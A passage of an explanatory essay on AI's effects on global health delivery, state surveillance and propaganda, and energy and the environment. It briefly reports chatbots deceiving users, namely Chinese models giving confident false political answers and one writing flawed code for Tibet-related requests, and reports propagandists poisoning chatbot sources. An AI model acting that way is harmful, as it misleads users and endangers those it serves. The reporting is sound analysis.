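The best-known figures for the resulting deaths come from models. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including more than 4.5 million children under five, if the cuts to the American aid agency USAID lasted. They compared death rates in countries and years with more and less USAID money, then used that relationship to project future deaths. They adjusted for other influences such as income, but USAID's effect is hard to separate completely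 from that of other donors and of governments working in the same places, so their total is quite uncertain.

Another study, in *The Lancet HIV*, projected that cuts to HIV funding would cause between 0.8 million and 2.9 million extra deaths by 2030. The highest figure is for a scenario in which the main American HIV programme stopped at once and nobody replaced it. That programme has shrunk but still exists, and it is helping to buy lenacapavir.

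HIV deaths don't yet appear to have risen. The WHO estimates that 570,000 people died of HIV-related causes in 2025, compared with more than 600,000 in 2024. These figures are estimates too, because many of the affected countries don't register most deaths. The cuts may still have done harm, since deaths might have fallen further without them and people who stop HIV treatment usually survive for some years. But the cuts don't explain every setback. allAfrica points out that South Africa's progress against HIV began to stall in 2019, six years before the American cuts.

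### Testing Amodei's guess

The history of HIV treatment suggests that Amodei was optimistic to guess that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In 1996 researchers showed that combinations of drugs could keep people with HIV alive, and American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half the following year. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year until the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year in 2001. The Global Fund and the American HIV programme started soon afterwards. Yet at the end of 2006 only about 2 million people in low- and middle-income countries were on treatment, 28% of those who needed it by the standards of the time. Worldwide, treatment did not reach half of all people with HIV until about 20 years after the discovery.

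Price was only one cause of the delay. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back treatment even when cheap drugs were available. Researchers at Harvard estimated that the government's delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

Other products have reached poor countries faster. In December 2010 Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger began mass vaccination with MenAfriVac, a meningitis vaccine that cost less than 50 cents a dose. Within about four years health workers had vaccinated more than 200 million people across Africa's meningitis belt, and the strain the vaccine targets had almost disappeared there. Before designing the vaccine, the developers had asked African health officials what they could afford. One dose was enough, and health workers could give it to nearly everyone under 30 without testing them first.

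Amodei's guess is also harder to meet for a stream of discoveries than for a single one. Suppose AI produces one important treatment a year for ten years, and each treatment reaches another 5% of the poor people who need it each year. After ten years, the first treatment has reached 50% of the poor people who need it and the last has reached 5%, with an average of about 28%. For the average to be 50%, each treatment would have to reach about another 9% a year. HIV treatment reached just under another 3% a year in its first decade.

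Doctors Without Borders said that the original plan to reach 2 million people with lenacapavir covered less than 10% of global need, which implies that more than 20 million people need it. Reaching 3 million by the end of 2028 would therefore cover at most 15% of them after three and a half years, or about 4% a year. That would be faster than the rollout of HIV treatment but less than half the speed that Amodei's guess requires, even though the manufacturer is cooperative and the price is very low.

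AI might also speed up delivery by preparing the documents that regulators require, predicting which clinics will run out of stock and reminding people to come back. In Mali, a more reliable phone app more than doubled the chance that community health workers completed their minimum number of home visits. Such help does little if a donor has stopped paying the workers.

### Where discovery matters and where delivery does

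For most of the deaths that make poor countries less healthy than rich ones, getting existing medicine to people is now a bigger obstacle than discovering new medicine. This is clearest for young children and for HIV. Discovery matters more for tuberculosis than people in rich countries might expect, and it matters most for diseases that no country can cure.

| Condition | What already works | What mainly limits health now |
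|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, diarrhoea and measles in children | Vaccines, antibiotics and rehydration salts | Delivery |
| HIV | Lifelong treatment, daily preventive pills and lenacapavir | Delivery, though a cure or vaccine would need discovery |
| Cervical cancer | A vaccine and screening | Delivery |
| Malaria | Bed nets, drugs and two vaccines | Mostly delivery, but drug resistance and four-dose vaccines make discovery important |
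| Tuberculosis | Drugs that cure most patients in four to six months | Both, since there is no reliable vaccine for adults |
| Dementia and many other cancers | Little that cures | Discovery |

New medicines must also be tested before they reach patients, which takes money as well as time. In 2019 researchers reported that an experimental tuberculosis vaccine called M72 had prevented about half of the cases of lung disease among infected adults. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but the final large trial did not start until 2024, after two foundations had agreed to provide up to $550 million. The trial would probably have started sooner if the vaccine had had a richer market, but a better molecule would not have sped it up.

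A discovery can make a medicine easier to deliver. The generic injection costs about the same as the daily pills, but people don't have to remember it every morning or hide a bottle from their families. A single-dose malaria vaccine, or a tuberculosis drug that worked in a week, would save clinics a great deal of work. If AI makes medicines much cheaper to design, these would be among the most valuable to develop. But companies earn little from saving rural nurses a few visits, so someone else would probably have to pay for the research.

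## How governments already use AI on their citizens

Many governments have already bought AI for their police, though their clinics and schools have none. Facial recognition is the best-studied case because economists could match Chinese government purchasing records with reports of protests. There is less evidence about censorship and propaganda, and hardly any about whether AI has kept in power a ruler who would otherwise have fallen.

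### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) searched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province wanted a system covering at least 30 million people. The paper compared these purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020.

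Police in China bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after local unrest. But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so the researchers used the weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases. When people are protesting elsewhere in the country, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a city's residents protest too, and storms have little to do with what the police already planned to buy. Police also bought more after unrest that the weather had made more likely, which suggests that the unrest was the cause.

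It is harder to tell whether the AI reduced protests. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places could make AI look like a cause of protests. The study instead looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets, and tested if it had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference. If such weather normally led to eight extra incidents, there would be six with more AI and four with more of both.

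AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not have this effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities. But the true reduction from AI alone could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Police forces that bought a lot of AI may also have been harsher in other ways, although differences in police hiring don't explain the result. The protest data come from news reports, so they would miss any protests that the police kept out of the news rather than prevented.

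The suppliers benefited too. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%, including some for commercial customers such as shops. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Besides money, police contracts can give companies data, including street video, for training their software. This weakens the hope that repressive countries will fall behind in technology, at least in fields where repression creates demand. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

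Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new ones worked at desks. This partly fits the theory that AI makes rulers less dependent on people, but officers still had to check the AI's matches and make the arrests.

### Surveillance exports

A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), counted 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. American companies sold mostly to mature democracies, while Chinese sales were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries.

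Such counts are rough. Greitens (2020) notes that two research institutes' reports on Chinese surveillance exports covered 43 and 52 countries, while the Chinese company Huawei claimed that its "safe city" systems served more than 100 countries and regions. The true number is probably somewhere in between, because Huawei has a reason to exaggerate.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced technologies in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. The countries that bought more during unrest also tended to hold less fair elections later. One of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are so small that, if the purchases made no difference, chance alone would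 produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

Beraja and colleagues think a decision to tighten control may lead repressive governments both to buy more surveillance AI and to hold worse elections. The same kinds of government also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. Elections seem to have got worse after purchases of American surveillance AI too, though this estimate is less certain, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than which country the AI comes from.

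*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* studies 153 Huawei projects from 2000 to 2017 to try to separate the technology's effects from the intentions of the governments that received it. It compares each recipient with a weighted mix of countries that didn't receive Huawei technology, chosen to match the recipient's earlier record as closely as possible. If the recipient then becomes more repressive than the mix, the technology may be the reason. The study finds that Huawei's technology helped autocracies monitor people and censor the internet, but had no such effect in democracies. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research, attributes the difference to institutions that can resist abuses, such as civil society groups and the news media.

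This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but two countries can have identical records until one ruler decides to crack down, and he may order the equipment because of that decision. In addition, much of what Huawei sold was ordinary telecommunications equipment rather than AI.

Gagliardone (2020) found that more Chinese financing for communications in Africa had not led to more authoritarianism. He disputes the idea that Chinese technology spreads Chinese politics there, but accepts that some governments have abused the systems. Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition against dissent after protests and considered linking it to tax and immigration records, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Nyabiage notes in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* that governments usually say they want the equipment to fight crime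 and terrorism, and this is no doubt true of some of them.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that surveillance AI helps governments that already want to repress people, but little evidence that it turns secure democracies into autocracies. This is roughly what Toyama's amplification thesis predicts. Cameras installed by a democracy could still be used for repression, because a later leader can inherit them, as the Nazis inherited the Weimar government's radio system.

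### Censored chatbots and automated propaganda

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also made more mistakes when they did answer. Unlike a refusal, a confident false answer gives users no sign that information is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

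Other tests found subtler effects. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims four times as often as American models. The centre has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the result agrees with Pan and Xu's. The security company CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but 27% when the request said the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental result of political training than deliberate sabotage.

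Censorship can also affect chatbots made in free countries. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when people ask in Chinese than in English, because much of the Chinese text available for training repeats state media. Developers can undo some of the censorship in models that are free to modify, such as DeepSeek's. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one of these to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre, though a retrained model is of little use to people whose government blocks it.

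AI has made propaganda easier to produce, though there is little evidence so far that it has changed many minds. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a website in a Russian-linked campaign that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment readers found them about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones. However, in 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, and found that none had meaningfully increased its audience by doing so.

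Propagandists may also try to reach people through chatbots by filling the web with false stories for the models to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network called Pravda 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of only 5% in a test of four chatbots. The chatbots tended to cite Pravda's sites when asked about obscure claims that more reliable sources hadn't covered. Both figures could be accurate for the questions asked, but the lower one is probably closer to what ordinary users see.

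These effects look much smaller than those in the persuasion experiments, perhaps because participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot for several minutes. If most people come to rely on a few chatbots for news, whoever controls those chatbots will have a similar chance to persuade them every day.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over who should decide how the military may use AI. The Department of Defense was already using Anthropic's Claude models under terms of use that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

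In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that the law had fallen behind AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He also said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them.

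Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) pointed out that the two sides might mean different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous". For example, if buying and combining commercial records is legal, the Pentagon might not call it mass surveillance.

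The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened to either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

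Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and wrote that he would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. Hegseth said the company wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The Pentagon later argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

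Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. She also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, a senior Pentagon official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

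In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some military tasks. The judges in the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court had applied a law that requires a hostile motive, while the Washington majority held that the law in its case does not.

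Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage companies from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing, and the court had not yet decided when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November.

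Hegseth had a good point about authority, because Americans can vote out a president but not the head of an AI company. But elections may not be enough to control an agency that keeps its surveillance secret, and Congress had not updated the law. A company's refusal also offers limited protection, since the government can use another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic's talks failed. Still, Anthropic could refuse in public and sue the government, and it won one of its two cases, whereas in a dictatorship it would probably have had to comply.

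### AI in the hands of citizens

Journalists, opposition parties and activists use AI too. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the government arrested reporters, so several news outlets used two AI-generated presenters to read the news instead of people the police could recognise. In Pakistan, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan used an AI copy of his voice to deliver a speech at an online rally in December 2023. Two months later, candidates the party backed won more seats than any other group, although the speech may have had little to do with the result.

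AI has also helped people investigate the powerful. In 2016, volunteers in Brazil built a program called Rosie to find suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. For the Pandora Papers, journalists used machine learning to help sort 11.9 million leaked files about offshore companies. Activists have used facial recognition to identify police officers who hid their identities at protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021). In Portland, Oregon, a developer confirmed that a city ban on facial recognition in public places didn't cover his private use. But a government often has identity photographs of the whole population, while activists have to find pictures of officers wherever they can.

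AI can also help people get around censorship. In 2019 Kevin Bock and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced Geneva, a program that tries many ways of rearranging internet traffic and keeps those that get past the censors. It worked in China, India and Kazakhstan. Censors can block each method once they understand it, so the program has to keep finding new ones.

Nobody has measured the effects of these projects as carefully as Beraja and colleagues measured the effects of police purchases, so AI may have helped citizens more than the studies suggest. But exposing a ruler isn't enough to remove him from office. Venezuela's opposition collected and published official tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, showing that its candidate had won by about two to one. President Nicolás Maduro stayed in office because the army and police stood by him, and left only when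 American forces captured him in January 2026.

### From finding people to understanding them

Most of the measured effects come from software that recognises faces, which is far simpler than the AI of December 2026. Newer systems can also read and summarise what people write. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people. At the same ratio, China would need almost 8 million. Suppose instead that a government had AI read 10,000 words a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people. That is about 13,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies charge. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price that small models had reached by 2025, reading everything would cost

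13,000 × 365 × 1.4 billion × ($0.10 / 1 million) ≈ $660 million a year

This is well under 1% of what China spends on public security. The government would still have to collect the messages, and a small model would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, officers would have 1.4 million innocent people to investigate. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, so this surveillance could become much more effective long before superintelligence.

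There is much less evidence about a government that no longer needs human officers. Every police force in these studies still relied on them, and no government has yet replaced them with machines. Amodei's hope that superintelligent advisers would help dissidents is also untested, because no population has had such advisers of its own.

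## Energy, emissions and nature: measurements and physical limits

The environmental effects of AI are easier to measure than the political ones, because power companies meter electricity and satellites record forest loss. So far AI uses a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. Estimates of what it could save are larger but much less certain. If machines made the economy grow as fast as some optimists hope, that growth would affect the environment more than AI's electricity use or the savings would.

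### What data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates data centres' electricity use mainly from server shipments. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% in a year. The world used 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so the data centres' share was about 1.7%. Besides running AI, data centres handle e-mail, films and banking. Those that mainly run AI used less than a third of the 485 TWh, but their use grew by 50%.

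In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in its November outlook the IEA forecast 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities causing about 75% of the increase. The April scenarios for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 TWh.

The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* finds that coal supplies about 30% of data centres' electricity, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear power 15%. In China, coal's share is nearly 70%. These shares are based on the power plants supplying local grids, not on the contracts that let companies say they run on renewables. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) puts data centres' emissions at 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.4% of the 41.6 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2024.

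The IEA now expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*. American developers also plan about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants to power data centres. If all of them were built and ran 60% of the time, they would emit roughly 380 million tonnes a year. That is more than the 350 million tonnes the IEA expected in April from all the world's data centres in 2035, so either many of these plants will never open or the forecast is too low.

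Estimates of data centres' water use differ widely. According to NDTV, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) puts the water footprint of data centres' electricity in 2030 at 9.3 trillion litres, enough for the basic household needs of everyone in sub-Saharan Africa. Down To Earth reports a forecast of 644 billion litres. Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate counts. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes research which found that roughly three-quarters of the water use of 472 large American data centres happens at power plants.

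Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of the fresh water people withdraw each year, but a data centre can still cause a shortage in a dry town. Saving water on site can increase total water use. Down To Earth notes that dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use but takes at least 0.3 kilowatt-hours of extra electricity. Aczel and colleagues' total implies that generating electricity uses almost 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the extra electricity would use about 3 litres, more than dry cooling saves. Wind or solar power would use far less.

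### What AI could save

In a 2025 paper in *npj Climate Action*, the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly 6 to 9% of today's total. About a tenth of the lower figure would be enough to offset the emissions the IEA expects from data centres.

Stern and colleagues looked at electricity, food and cars. They assumed that AI could help solar and wind farms produce up to 20% more from the same equipment, and that it could make electric cars and shared transport more attractive. The largest potential saving, up to 3 billion tonnes, depends on AI making substitutes for meat and dairy so good and cheap that a large share of consumers switch. That is possible, but American sales of plant-based meat have been falling for several years. Stern and colleagues say these savings could happen, but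 don't predict that they will.

The IEA's estimate is more cautious because it includes only AI tools that already exist. For example, one system adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 European buildings when electricity is scarce. If whole industries adopted such tools, they could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that homes, factories and vehicles use. The IEA also estimates how much extra energy people would use if AI made them richer:

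| Effect on world energy use in 2035 | Exajoules a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres' own electricity | 3.4 to 5.9 more | Demand for AI and supplies of chips fall within the IEA's scenarios |
| Savings from existing AI tools | Up to 13.5 less | Most factories, buildings and vehicle fleets adopt them |
| Extra economic growth | 6 to 19 more | AI raises world output by 1.3 to 3.8% |

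The IEA declines to add these figures up because some are much more certain than others. A rough sum ranges from a saving of 4 exajoules to an increase of 11, and if the tools achieve only half their potential, energy use rises in every case. Ordinary obstacles may also reduce the savings. For example, many regulators let electricity companies earn a return on what they build, so a company may prefer a new power line to software that lets the old one carry more.

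### Rebound

When a technology becomes more efficient, using it gets cheaper, so people use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres, then buys one that burns 4. Driving the same distance would save 400 litres a year. If cheaper driving leads to 12,000 kilometres a year, the saving is 320 litres, a rebound of 20%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, efficiency increases total fuel use. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased coal use in this way.

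Studies of cars and home heating usually find direct rebounds of 10 to 30%. Rebound across the whole economy is larger, because people spend the money they save on other things that use energy. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that it may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. That figure is uncertain because the evidence relies heavily on models.

Lighting shows how far demand can grow over a long period. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that light in Britain cost about one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while the average person used about 6,500 times as much of it. Rebound is often how poor people get light and warmth, so it can reduce poverty even though it reduces energy savings.

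AI itself has had an extreme rebound. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, which implies that they did about fifteen times as much work (10 × 1.5). Users have also moved to harder tasks. A short text answer from a mid-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours, while a reasoning agent can use about 50 watt-hours on a job, a thousand times as much.

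### Decoupling

Rebound would matter less if economies could grow while doing less damage, which economists call decoupling. Decoupling is relative if damage grows more slowly than output, and absolute if damage falls while output grows. The evidence for absolute decoupling is good for carbon in rich countries but poor for most other things.

Since 2000 world output has grown by 3.3% a year and energy use by 1.9%. In rich countries, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while income per person has risen by a quarter, according to the IEA. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’* that world carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that electricity use began growing faster than the economy in 2024. That isn't necessarily bad, because an electric car uses more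 electricity but no petrol. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have added to the air, so even if emissions have peaked, it will continue until they come close to zero.

The world's total farmland has hardly changed since 2000, although food production has risen by more than half. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that deforestation slowed from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million between 2015 and 2025. But that is still nearly the area of Bulgaria every year, and an old tropical forest supports far more species than the plantations that sometimes replace it.

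Since 2000, extraction of raw materials has grown almost as fast as economic output. According to the UN Environment Programme, people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of metals, minerals, fuels and crops in 1970 and now extract more than 100 billion tonnes a year. Copying software takes no ore, but building data centres, solar farms and robots takes a lot of copper, steel and concrete.

The Living Planet Index, which tracks thousands of animal populations, shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2020. A collapse in a few small populations can lower this average a lot, so it doesn't mean that 73% of wild animals have died. Still, few ecologists doubt that wildlife is declining, and on land the main cause is habitat loss. Unlike pollution, extinction may be impossible to undo even with better technology.

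### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a steelworks or a chatbot. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 240 watts for each square metre of its surface, so waste heat is negligible today. One per cent of that sunlight is 1,220 terawatts, 61 times present energy use. If energy use grew by 20% a year, it would reach that level in

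ln(61)/ln(1.20) ≈ 22.5 years

The heat would then amount to about 2.4 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide people have added since 1750 traps about 2.3, and all human influences on the climate total about 3. So even with no fossil fuels, waste heat would warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide does now, in addition to the warming that had already happened. Four more years of growth would double the waste heat. Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat stops building up once people stop using the energy.

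How soon waste heat reaches the limit depends mainly on how fast energy use grows. At 2% a year, it would take about 208 years. If output grew by 20% a year and energy use kept its present relation to output, energy use would grow by about 11.5% a year and waste heat would reach the limit in 38 years. A normal economy therefore has plenty of time to deal with waste heat, but an economy in a Singularity might not.

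Solar power collected on Earth adds less heat than nuclear power because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the sunlight and turns 20% into electricity. On a dark roof that also reflects 10%, the panel adds no heat, since the electricity only moves some of the heat elsewhere. On pale desert sand that reflects 35%, the panel absorbs 25 more units of every 100 units of sunlight than the sand would, and makes 20 units of electricity. A nuclear plant would add about 60 units of heat to make the same amount of electricity. Fusion and solar power beamed from space also add new heat to the Earth, so neither avoids the limit.

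But at a generous average of 40 watts per square metre, generating 1,220 terawatts of solar power would take about 30 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Africa. Machines could avoid both problems by gathering and using the energy in space, where the heat would never reach Earth. That may be possible eventually, but until then very fast growth on Earth would have to heat the planet or cover a large area of it with panels.

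### The optimistic case

Kurzweil's hope for cheap solar power looks much more realistic than it did in 2005. Solar met more than a quarter of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, more than any other source, according to *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (Razzouk, 2026). *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the IEA expects renewables to generate half the world's electricity by 2035. All this could happen without superintelligence, though superintelligence might speed it up by inventing better batteries and planning grids.

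Evans reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, warming reaches 1.7°C, stays above 1.5°C for decades and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Reversing those 0.2 degrees would require removing about 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than ten years of present emissions, in addition to any removals that offset continuing emissions.

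Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air use roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Removing 440 billion tonnes over 50 years would take about 17,600 TWh a year, more than 60% of the world's current electricity use. Better machines could use much less, but the physical minimum is about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne, because carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air and separating it takes work. At that minimum, removing the same amount would take about as much electricity each year as data centres will use in 2030. A superintelligence is unlikely to reach the minimum, but even getting halfway would make carbon removal far more practical.

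Food production offers the biggest chance to help wild species. Farming takes up almost half of the world's habitable land, and livestock and their feed use about four-fifths of that while supplying less than a fifth of people's calories. If AI helped companies brew milk and meat proteins in tanks at prices farmers couldn't match, an area larger than Africa could return to nature. But the landowners would have to allow it, and they might choose to earn money from solar panels or timber instead.

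AI already helps people cope with environmental damage. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European weather model on about 90% of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Earlier storm warnings save lives where people have shelters and roads to reach them, but they don't protect coral reefs or forests. Better forecasts also prevent a little environmental damage by helping grid operators waste less wind power, as the IEA found in Chile.

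### The politics of removing carbon and cooling the planet

Each country has an incentive to let others pay for carbon removal, because all countries benefit no matter who pays. Countries have not agreed on who should pay. Rich countries released most of the carbon dioxide already in the air, but China now emits more than any other country. Many environmental groups fear that oil companies and governments will use the promise of later removal as an excuse to delay emissions cuts. So far the market for permanent removal depends heavily on voluntary buyers, and by 2025 Microsoft had bought more than half of everything sold.

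Cooling the planet artificially creates nearly the opposite problem. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could maintain a similar haze by releasing sulphur dioxide continuously. By one estimate, this would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which many governments could afford alone. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that whoever wanted the most cooling could then set the temperature for everyone.

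Countries would disagree about the right temperature. India might want much more cooling than Russia, and either could blame the haze for a drought. Governments have barely begun to discuss this. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 they could not agree on a Swiss proposal for an expert group on the subject, and several African countries favoured an agreement not to use the technology. That year Harvard researchers abandoned a small outdoor experiment that the Sámi Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Europe, had opposed.

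The haze would also not reduce ocean acidity, and somebody would have to renew it for as long as the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. If a war interrupted the flights, most of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. A superintelligence could predict the effects on each country's rainfall far better than present models do, and perhaps work out fair compensation. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but it would also make it easier for one government to act alone with confidence.

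### An economy that does not need nature

Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, sets out the pessimistic case as a thought experiment. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) imagines superintelligent machines that faithfully serve companies in a world where few laws restrain markets. Companies that keep more of their earnings can invest more, so they outgrow the rest. What they keep is roughly

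output − wages − payments to investors − wear and tear − taxes

The environment affects this sum only by changing how much companies can produce, so the sum excludes any forest that adds nothing to output, even if people love it.

Environmental damage sometimes limits itself today because it hurts the industry that causes it. When the cod off Newfoundland collapsed in 1992, for example, the fishing stopped. Pueyo thinks that very advanced technology would weaken this check, because companies could use energy to replace almost anything they now take from nature. They could recover scattered minerals or copy whatever makes a species commercially valuable. Machines also don't eat, so an economy in which machines mostly served other machines could lose its bees and topsoil without losing much income. Companies would then have less reason to protect nature, much as a ruler who no longer needs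 citizens' work has less reason to protect them.

Pueyo also expects efficiency to make things worse. If machines produced ten times as much from each tonne of ore and each hectare, companies intent on growth would have more reason to use every tonne and hectare they could get. He accepts that output might grow without more materials, for example through online services. But like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that people could be outbid for land and food.

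Pueyo's conclusion follows fairly well from his assumptions, but these are extreme. He assumes almost no political limits on companies, whereas governments have banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and protected about 17% of the world's land. Many people value wild places for reasons unrelated to economic output, and richer people can afford to protect more of them. Pueyo thinks disaster is avoidable, partly because company owners would also be in danger and so have a reason to support change.

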